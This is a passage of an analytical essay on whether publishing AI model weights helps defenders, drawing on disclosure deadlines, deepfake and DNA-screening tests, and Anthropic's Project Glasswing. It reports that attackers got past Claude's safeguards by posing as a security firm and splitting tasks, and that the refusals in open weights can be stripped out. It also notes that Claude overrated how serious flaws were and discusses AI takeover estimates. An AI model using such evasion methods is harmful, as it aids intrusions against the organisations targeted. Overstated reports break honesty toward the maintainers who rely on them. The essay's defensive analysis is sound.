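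So the figures on attacks after disclosure don't apply to the release of model weights. They measure the effect of information about one weakness, usually when a fix is already being prepared, whereas people can use a model against many weaknesses for years. The evidence on deadlines is more useful because it concerns how defenders respond to a set date.

### What a release date for weights could do

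Suppose a developer announces in January that it will publish a model's weights in 120 days. Software vendors would have much the same incentive as they do under a Project Zero deadline. The date would also help a security chief ask for money, since "this model will be available to criminals on 1 May" is a better reason than a general warning about AI. Email companies would have a deadline for improving their filters, but the date would not give them the examples they need to do so.

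The announcement would work best alongside private reports of specific flaws. If the developer used the model to find flaws in the first 30 days and reported each with a 90-day deadline, all those deadlines would pass before the release. At the pace of Project Zero's 2026 reports, vendors would have fixed about 80% of the flaws by then. Users would still need to install the fixes, and vendors would have less time to fix flaws that the model found later.

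Announcing a publication date helps much less when a defender can't finish in time. In the invented vendor example, announcing publication for day 30 caused a large extra loss, and the vendor still took 60 days. A hospital that needs 36 months to replace its equipment would be in a similar position if the weights were released after four months, though it might bring forward some cheaper measures, such as better backups. Announcing a date also won't persuade those who don't bear the losses to act, such as the DNA sellers for which screening is unprofitable.

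The hardest problem is making the deadline credible. Vendors take Project Zero seriously because it almost always enforces its deadlines. Google extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which it allowed 216 days. The team can be strict because publishing one unrepaired flaw rarely causes a disaster. A developer that believes its model could cause one should be willing to postpone the release if defenders aren't ready, but defenders who know this have less reason to hurry.

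A readiness condition weakens companies' incentive to prepare, because preparing slowly helps to keep the dangerous model private. This is a fair criticism of removing the deadline from coordinated disclosure, as Marks did. Adding a fixed deadline would restore the pressure, but it would mean publishing a model that society may be unable to withstand. The developer could adapt Project Zero's extension and postpone release only briefly, when a named company has committed to finish a particular repair. That would work for a few large vendors but not for thousands of hospitals, since some hospitals will always be late.

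Defenders can also get a credible date without the developer publishing anything. If open models usually catch up within about half a year, defenders can expect the capability to circulate by then even if its first developer never releases the weights. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, it in effect announced a deadline it couldn't extend. Such a forecast is vaguer than a release date and easier to ignore. But defenders who believe it have much the same reason to hurry as if the developer had promised to publish, and they don't lose the months before a competitor catches up.

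## Can defenders get attack data before release?

An email company that knows when an AI model will be released has a reason to improve its phishing filter beforehand, but it has no phishing emails written with the model to train the filter on. Filters and detectors like this one best support the objection's second premise, that defenders lack data until a capability circulates.

Anyone with access to a new model can quickly produce samples of what it writes or draws, but only criminals can show how they will use it. If these tools need only samples of the model's output, defenders don't have to wait for attacks or for the weights to be released.

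### A detector made from the generator

The best-known argument that defenders need the model itself comes from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), published a few months after OpenAI held back GPT-2. The paper introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, website and date. Zellers and colleagues were worried about propaganda, with some reason. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters scored the new versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

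Zellers and colleagues then trained several detectors to tell Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of each. The best existing models were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector made from Grover was right 92% of the time. The researchers concluded that if developers kept generators private, there would be "little recourse" against attackers who built their own. They estimated that building one would cost about $25,000. They gave Grover to other researchers and planned to release it publicly.

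The gap between 73% and 92% accuracy exaggerates the value of having the generator, because the Grover detector was also over four times as large as its biggest rival. Against articles from the largest Grover, a smaller Grover detector scored 79.5%, and a GPT-2 detector of the same size scored 70.1%. So about 9 points came from using the same kind of model as the generator, and another 12 from using a bigger one. A Grover detector trained on Grover's articles also detected GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy.

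The researchers made all the fake articles themselves, and nobody had used Grover in an attack. The experiment supports giving defenders access to a good generator, but it is evidence against the claim that they need samples of real attacks.

Zellers and colleagues also tested a defender who has only a smaller version of Grover and a few articles from the largest one. The defender used the smaller version to generate the rest of the 5,000 articles. With 16 to 256 articles from the largest model, the detector scored about 78%. Without the smaller model's articles, it did no better than guessing. Guessing would score 50% and the best result was about 92%, so the smaller model's articles and a few from the largest model closed two-thirds of the gap.

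If phishing filters behaved the same way, their makers could do much of the work before release. But the two Grovers had the same design and were trained on the same news articles, so this is close to the best case for imitating one model with another. A new model from another company may differ from its predecessors in more than size.

### Detectors in real use

Deepfake detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media that people had found online in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit service that checked suspicious media for journalists and later for the public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it, mainly by tracing each item to its source and looking for signs of AI.

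Chandra and colleagues scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They tested free, publicly available detectors, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. For each kind of detector, the table shows the one that did best after retraining.

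| Detector | AUC on its original test material | AUC on the 2024 collection | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that the free detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the fall calculated from the individual video scores is about 41%. Guessing scores 0.5, so a fall of this size removes most of a detector's value. The best commercial products were right 78% of the time on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, below the 90% or more that the researchers expected of a human analyst. The audio results are probably too high, because the labellers relied partly on commercial detectors when they couldn't trace a clip.

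This is the best evidence for the objection's second premise. Testing on real-world material exposed the failure, and training on that material recovered much of the lost accuracy, at least for audio and video. The material also contained tricks that the older test sets lacked. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 18% lower on audio with background music. Researchers could easily have added music to their own fakes, but apparently few had thought of it.

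Circulation didn't produce good detectors by itself, though. People had been able to download Stable Diffusion for about two years, and the free image detectors still performed close to chance. Someone had to collect the fakes and verify that they were fake. The expense limited the size of Chandra and colleagues' collection, which they consider too small for large-scale training. Some of the fake videos also appeared to come from generators without open weights, such as OpenAI's Sora, which the company offered only as a service.

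Tests from 2026 show that the problem has persisted:

- *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) paired seven detectors with nine sources of generated video. In 26 of the 63 pairings, the detector did worse than guessing.
- *DF26* (2026) tried newer generators on scenes of people speaking in public. Several leading detectors were near chance, and some did well on one generator and failed on another.
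- *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) put 10,000 real and fake videos through the kind of compression that happens when people repost them. This strips out the faint traces that many detectors look for. Most of the detectors built on models that handle both images and text called nearly everything real.

In each case the researchers tested the detectors on videos made for that purpose, so they could find weaknesses without waiting for criminals to exploit them. Four of the generators in *DF26* were closed, which shows that outsiders can make such videos without the model weights.

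Fixing a detector takes more varied data than finding out that it fails, which gives open weights an advantage. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, describes researchers training detectors on thousands of generators released by members of the public. A handful of hosted services couldn't provide that much variety.

### Testing DNA screening without an attacker

Real attacks using synthetic DNA are so rare that screening software would hardly ever improve if defenders could learn only from them. Twist Bioscience, a major DNA seller, referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Its head of biosecurity thinks the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA may be close to zero.

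In autumn 2023, Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann decided to create the missing data. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they wondered whether someone could use AI to rewrite a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it, much as one can reword a sentence without changing its meaning.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) describe a test of screening software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source design software to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, all on computers, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They then gave the variants to four developers of screening software. The programs caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

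The team followed the practice of coordinated disclosure and published in October 2025, after the developers had upgraded their software. The published detection rates measure different things:

| | Share of variants caught |
|---|---|
| One of the weaker programs, before the repair, all variants | About 23% |
| Average after the repair, all variants | 72% |
| Average after the repair, variants judged more likely to work | 97% |

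The rates for all variants come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The 97% comes from an earlier version of the study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% matters most because an attacker can't use a variant that doesn't work. The repaired programs still missed about 3% of the variants that seemed likely to work.

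"Likely to work" was a computer's prediction, since nobody made the proteins. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, says it is unclear how severe the original gap was. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, find that study somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the design software may not be good enough to design proteins that both work and evade the repaired screening programs.

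The 2026 paper also tested whether the repaired programs could still recognise the variants when an order contained only short pieces of them. Two of the four could, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. But all of them compare orders with known sequences, so they will fail if design software can eventually make a working toxin that looks almost nothing like a natural one. Programs that predict what a sequence does might catch such a toxin, but none is ready for use.

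This case is strong evidence that defenders can make their own attack data, but weaker evidence that they can do so before a capability circulates. The design software was already public, so the repair came before any known attack but after release. A supporter of the objection could add that Horvitz was worried because the software was public. But the test didn't require public software. A developer with a private design tool could have run the same test and delayed publication until the screening companies had finished the repair.

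Imitation probably worked better for DNA than for video because the attacker has less freedom. A rewritten toxin still has to work, so with present tools it tends to keep some resemblance to the original, which the screening company has on file. A fake video only has to convince people, and each new generator may leave different traces, or none that survive reposting. Phishing seems to fall in between, because a model can vary the wording endlessly but the email still has to persuade someone to open a file, follow a link or send money.

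Another limit of made-up attacks is that testers find only the weaknesses they think of. Arturo Casadevall, a Johns Hopkins microbiologist who praised the DNA test, asked in the NPR story that Michigan Public republished, "what vulnerabilities don't we know about that will require future corrections?" Real attackers sometimes reveal such vulnerabilities, as the people who put music behind their fake audio did.

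### What a hosted service records

Defenders can also learn from real attackers while a developer withholds the weights, because some of them use the monitored service. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

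Because the model ran through Anthropic's own service, the company could see how the attackers had got around its safeguards. They had pretended to work for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. The company could also see where the model failed, for example when its results listed passwords that didn't work. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection of similar behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports about accounts they have banned.

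If the same group had downloaded an open model instead, the model's developer would have seen none of this. The victims might have found traces of the break-in, but not the instructions given to the model, and they might never have learned that an AI was involved.

| Source of data | What it shows | Who has it first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted service | The attacker's instructions, including failed attempts | The developer | Attackers who avoid monitored services |
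| Misuse of open weights | The finished email, fake or break-in | Victims, email companies and social media platforms | Most failed attempts, the method and often the model used |
| Test attacks | Everything, with correct labels | The testers | Whatever the testers didn't think of |

Whether open release produces more usable data depends on who needs it. An email company would probably get more, since more criminals could use the model and their emails would arrive on its servers. The developer would get less, because careful criminals would switch to the downloaded version and only the less careful ones would stay on the monitored service. DNA companies would gain very little data either way unless attacks became much more common.

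The developer's records help others only if it shares them. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's November report for leaving out technical traces, such as network addresses and malicious files. Other companies could have used these to look for the same intruders. Similarly, a company that makes phishing filters needs the emails themselves, not just a general account of how criminals wrote them. This problem is much easier to fix than a lack of data, though, because the developer already has the examples to share.

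### Why outside researchers want the weights

Some defensive work requires a model's weights, not just samples. A hosted model may refuse to write a phishing email for a researcher, just as closed models refused requests from Hugging Face when it was under attack. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals and generate enough examples to build a filter. They can also retrain the model, as an attacker might, to test whether a defense still works against the altered version.

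Weights can also be used to build a defense. Zellers and colleagues made their detector by taking a copy of Grover from slightly earlier in its training and teaching it to classify articles. An outsider can't do that through a service that only returns text. The developer could build such a detector itself, but publishing its weights would probably reveal much of the generator, so the developer would have to offer the detector as a service too.

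None of this requires giving the weights to everyone at once. Zellers and colleagues gave researchers access first. Chandra and colleagues share their collection of fakes only with people who can show that they work on detection or belong to a research institution. For the DNA study, an independent nonprofit decides who may see the sensitive data. Each arrangement gives some defenders access without opening it to the general public, but somebody has to decide who qualifies and will sometimes turn away a person who would have done good work.

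Limited access can't reproduce the variety of models that follows a public release. Once people can download an image or video generator, they retrain it for their own purposes, and a detector that recognises the original may miss the altered versions. A few research teams could make dozens of such versions in advance, but not thousands, and they wouldn't know which ones criminals would prefer.

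## Does showing defenders a capability privately do the work of release?

The objection's third premise is that defenders have no concrete threat to design against until a capability circulates. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to show defenders such a threat earlier. Each company let selected organisations use a model that was unusually good at hacking, told everyone else roughly what it could do, and kept the weights private. If defenders then did much of the work they would otherwise have done after a release, demonstrating a capability can replace releasing it.

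### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It offered the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

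Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could scan their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

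Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) extended access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, provided they met the company's security requirements. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. This ended Glasswing as a separate arrangement after six months.

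Everyone outside the programme had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. The company published details of a few flaws that the software's owners had already repaired, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For flaws still awaiting repair, it published hashes, which are short codes computed from a description of each flaw. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the description when it published the hash.

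Britain's AISI provided better evidence, because it tested the model directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI) reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second one that the first version could not.

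Because these networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them. That is still a fairly concrete threat, and many hospitals and town councils have similarly weak networks.

### OpenAI's version

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features. OpenAI planned to extend them later to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue, one level of its Daybreak access programme.

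Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to organisations in Daybreak. The version they received allowed common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026), and ordinary paying users were due to get the model within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This makes Astra a weaker test than Mythos, since a company that repaired more flaws in September might have been alarmed by what the testers had or might have been using the version on sale.

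### What organisations with access did

Mozilla published the most useful figures. It used Mythos to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them all in one April release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them, although an attacker would usually have to combine several to take over the browser.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month during 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos found roughly 310 of the April flaws, counting some that Mozilla fixed in other releases. Without those, Mozilla would still have fixed about 115, more than four times its usual monthly total in 2025.

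This is strong evidence against a preparation rate near zero. If Mozilla's April pace was only a tenth of what it would manage with the weights in circulation, the full pace would be over 4,000 repaired flaws a month. That is hard to believe, because more than 100 people had already contributed code to the April effort.

Mozilla also reports that this work began with a private report from Anthropic about flaws in Firefox. Anthropic sent it in February, two months before the public heard of Mythos. After fixing the flaws, Mozilla built its own system for finding more, using Claude Opus 4.6, a model that was already public. It could then switch to Mythos quickly when it got access.

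Other partners also reported gains, though mostly through Anthropic. Its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), credits the company and about 50 partners with finding over 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual. These figures are less informative than Mozilla's because most count flaws found, and finding a flaw doesn't help users until someone repairs it.

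### What maintainers did with the reports

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects and sent the results to their maintainers. Most of these maintainers never used Mythos. They received descriptions of specific flaws, which are concrete threats, but no extra staff.

By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%.

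Some of these reports were recent, so the early ones give a fairer measure. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97. By late August, about 96 days later, maintainers had repaired 421 in total. Even if all 421 were among the flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only about 26% of that group. By comparison, vendors fixed 80% of the flaws in Project Zero's 2026 reports within 90 days.

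The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers. Project Zero mostly reports to companies such as Google and Microsoft, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic may miss repairs that a project makes without announcing them. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an outside check, so some of them may describe flaws that don't exist.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the records in more detail for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The dashboard reported 421 repairs, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's accuracy because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than repaired ones. That is weaker evidence than it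 looks, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn merely because someone edited its details and gave it a new hash.

The dates also allow a rough test of the objection. If circulation prompted serious work, repairs should have sped up sharply after GLM-5.3, the open model that nearly matched Mythos on a test of browser attacks, came out around the end of August. Between 22 May and late August, maintainers repaired 324 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or 3.4 a day. From then until 2 November they repaired another 208, or 3.1 a day. The pace fell slightly, so on these figures the preparation rate was about 1.

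I would not put much weight on the exact number, since Anthropic updates the records in batches and revises them. The maintainers may also have been busy with reports from other people, so their total output may have risen even though this part of it didn't. That would fit Lambert's impression that more people were making repairs in October. But the figures suggest that a shortage of volunteers' time limited these repairs more than any lack of a visible threat did.

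### Defenders who had only heard the news

Organisations with access can make private demonstration look more effective than it is, because Anthropic also gave them a powerful tool, free credits and often a list of their own security flaws. Only organisations that got none of these can show whether demonstration alone prompts people to act.

Anthropic's May report claims that Glasswing spurred many others to scan their code with models already on sale, but gives no number. It does say that customers of Claude Security, a product that uses a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies fixing their own code. But the product had just launched, so the customers may have been responding to a new tool rather than to news about Mythos.

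The history of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, suggests that some of this work would have happened anyway. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never got it. Someone else eventually ran one scan for him. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan listed five "confirmed" flaws and that his team accepted one, which was of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

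Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the arrival of many good AI-assisted security reports to about March, before Anthropic's announcement. Mozilla's output had also more than doubled by then. In both cases, defenders seem to have sped up because models they could already use had become good at finding flaws. This somewhat supports OpenAI's old argument for gradual deployment, but it doesn't support publishing weights, since Mozilla's early gains came from a model that Anthropic offers only as a service.

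Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust. AISI's results don't really contradict them, because those results concern carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and finding flaws is only part of that. curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs in existence. But a demonstration works only on people who believe it, and Stenberg and Schneier had read a lot about Mythos and were unconvinced.

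The best evidence that the news affected budgets is still IBM's follow-up survey of breached organisations. Most of them can't have been Glasswing partners, since Glasswing had only about 50 partners at the time, but nobody yet knows how much of the planned money they spent.

Governments also reacted, mainly by reconsidering what AI companies may release. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the announcement appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation. Within months, officials placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and limited the release of GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes. Neither restriction repaired any software. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for federal action on defense and found a letter in which members of Congress asked for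 better coordination.

I think it is plausible but unproven that demonstrating a capability improves defences at organisations that have neither the model nor a report about their own code. Hearing about Mythos probably made some of them more willing to spend on security, but there is much less evidence that it led them to repair flaws.

### Who was left out, and who chose

Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Glasswing "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the means to defend themselves. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, which is one in a thousand even if only 200,000 need them.

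Much of this matters less than it seems from the ratio, because a small hospital doesn't write its own operating system. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits. A hospital with no security staff also couldn't do much with a downloaded model. It needs someone to install updates and replace old machines, and neither a private demonstration nor a release provides that.

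Anthropic also chose the partners, which is uncomfortable because it sells the product it is rationing. OpenAI has a similar interest, since it regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Selection can also fail for mundane reasons such as delay. Stenberg maintains software used on billions of devices and is the sort of person such a programme is for, but he signed a contract and then waited for weeks.

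A developer can give more defenders access without publishing anything. Neowin reported that in the spring, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work, to thousands of developers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, and that body could also choose who takes part. Publishing the weights would let anyone use the model, including criminals. AI Futures Notes guesses that partner access misses most of the benefits of public release. That guess is more persuasive for public awareness than for software repair, where a few large vendors protect so many people.

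Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many approved defenders have met high refusal rates. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often and is available only to defenders the company has vetted. Refusals are a drawback of withholding capabilities, but developers can reduce them whenever they choose.

The slow pace of repairs is the most serious problem. As far as Anthropic knew, 4,458 of the flaws it had reported were still unrepaired in November. At 3.1 repairs a day, fixing them would take about four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs.

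That is a good reason not to expect a few months of private access to make software safe, but it is a poor argument for release. Publishing a model's weights would let more people find flaws, but finding them is no longer the difficult part. Funding maintainers would help more, and a developer can do that while withholding the model. Anthropic donated $4 million, which was 4% of the value of the credits it offered for using Mythos.

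### The capability gets out

By the autumn, open models had caught up with parts of what Mythos could do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in two outside tests of security work, one of them on finding flaws. In AISI's July tests, though, it only matched models from before Mythos. GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos, but its result on the browser test doesn't show that it could complete AISI's network attack.

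Researchers at Graphistry, which ran one of the June tests, suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim may be wrong. If it is right, offering a model to the public as a service can cause an open copy to circulate sooner. Limiting Mythos to partners would then have given defenders some extra time compared with an ordinary launch.

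It is harder to establish whether attacks followed. A victim usually sees the break-in but not the model behind it, so criminals could be using GLM-5.3 without anyone knowing. IBM's latest breach figures end in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's closed models. By early November, GLM-5.3 had been in circulation for only about two months, which is too short for a lack of reported attacks to be reassuring. A wave of attacks would not show that the private access had failed either, because there might have been more of them without it.

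### Would anyone hurry if the hold were permanent?

Defenders who heard about Mythos also heard that similar models would soon be widespread. Anthropic expected other companies to have them within a year and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's cybersecurity plan likewise describes frontier hacking ability as unlikely to stay concentrated, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Defenders were therefore responding both to the demonstration and to the limited time they had before similar models spread.

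Supporters of the objection have to accept that defenders can do a lot before a capability circulates, and that expecting it to circulate may be enough to make them act. But the best example in favor of withholding may have worked only because everyone knew it was temporary. If every developer had agreed to keep such models private indefinitely, security chiefs might have gone back to their other problems.

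A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose the defenses need 12 months of work at full speed. Defenders who expect open models within six months prepare at half speed, so they have done 3 months of work when the models arrive and are exposed for 9 months while they finish the rest at full speed. Defenders who believe the model will be held back permanently prepare at a tenth of full speed. If someone steals it after two years, these defenders have done 2.4 months of work and are exposed for 9.6 months, slightly longer than the first group, even though they had four times as long to prepare.

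The expected spread of open models can't be the only reason defenders act, though. Mozilla was fixing 20 to 30 flaws a month in 2025, and it built its new system in February after receiving reports about Firefox. A vendor that learns of a serious flaw has a reason to fix it whatever happens to the model that found it, because someone else may find it too. Anthropic's 90-day disclosure policy also puts pressure on vendors, even if no comparable model ever circulates. I suspect that specific reports would still prompt fixes under a permanent hold, and that general spending on new equipment and staff would fall most.

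A survey experiment could test part of this cheaply. Researchers could show security chiefs the same AISI results and tell some of them to expect an open equivalent in six months, others in five years, and others never. If the chiefs who expect it soonest ask for much more money, the deadline is mostly driving their requests, whereas similar requests from all three groups would point to the demonstration. Tracking actual budgets would be better still, since people commit money more freely in surveys than in practice.

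Repair records could show whether real defenders behave the same way. Vendors learned from AISI's July estimate of the lag that they had less time than its earlier figures had implied. If the expected date drives their repairs, vendors with engineers to spare should have sped up after July. Otherwise, the number of flaws they already knew about would explain their pace better. Mozilla's monthly totals from April to November, separated by who found each flaw, would be a good place to start. The open-source maintainers would be a poor test because they were already working as fast as they could.

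## When the first attack costs too much to learn from

A firm that waits for an attack before buying a defense is betting that it can absorb the damage. The theory behind the demand-pull account allows for cases where it can't. Barth and colleagues excluded catastrophic attacks from their theorem on reactive security, and Alexander made a similar exception for dangers that give no warning. So one can accept that waiting is often rational and still reject it for the kinds of misuse that people fear most.

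### A small loss and a large one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender can prevent every attack of a certain kind for $10,000 a year. If it waits, it loses $25,000 in the first attack, learns which weakness the attacker used, and then protects only that one for $2,000 a year. Even if the attack comes in the first year, waiting costs $25,000 + 9 × $2,000 = $43,000 over ten years, while prevention costs $100,000. Waiting is cheaper by the end of the third year.

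Now suppose the first attack would cost 10,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is 100 a year, ten times the price of prevention, so the defender should pay for prevention. After an attack, the defender would know enough to spend 2 a year instead of 10, but at a saving of 8 a year, it would take 1,250 years to recover the loss.

Prevention is not worth paying for if the chance of the large attack is below 0.1% a year, but nobody can measure such a small chance for something that has never happened. The example also assumes that prevention always works, that one payment covers every route an attacker might take, and that the defender bears the whole loss. A DNA company that skips screening would bear only part of it. A defender that loses 10,000 may also go bankrupt before it can use what it learned.

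The calculation is also about what defenders should do, so it can be right even if the objection is right that they won't do it. In that case, defenders would be unprepared for the first large attack, even though preparing would have been cheap.

### What an open model might cost in lives

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated how much harm releasing model weights could do to people in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could in fact provide this help.

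Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which such models are available only through well-guarded services. He put the death toll from COVID at around 30 million and thought the open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. Greenblatt mentions that a few extreme events could account for much of the harm, but he doesn't break the total down. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, largely because it depends on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

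If the added chance of such a pandemic is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance that a decade passes without one. Defenders waiting to learn from one would probably wait the whole decade, and if one did happen, it would kill millions of people.

Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open models could outweigh this cost, which he valued at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He argued for release because of a different danger, that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of that at roughly 30% and expected about 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights let safety researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

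If 20% of 8 billion people are expected to die, that is 1.6 billion deaths. A release that killed 100,000 people would then save as many lives as it took if it reduced the later deaths by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt doesn't present this calculation, but it shows why the later danger dominates his conclusion. It also makes the conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might increase the later danger by helping more people build powerful AI. A commenter on the essay pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

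He concluded that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the harm, but he wouldn't campaign for release because it meant accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against release. He expected to oppose open weights for more capable models, such as ones that could greatly speed up AI research or help design new biological weapons.

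None of this depends on defenders learning from attacks. Greenblatt worried that a widely reported early attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. If so, both attackers and defenders would learn from the first attack, and the attackers might act on it sooner. He also thought that much better DNA screening, with strict checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models at this level. Having that defense in place before an attack would therefore greatly reduce the harm he counts in his calculation.

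### Where another estimate differs

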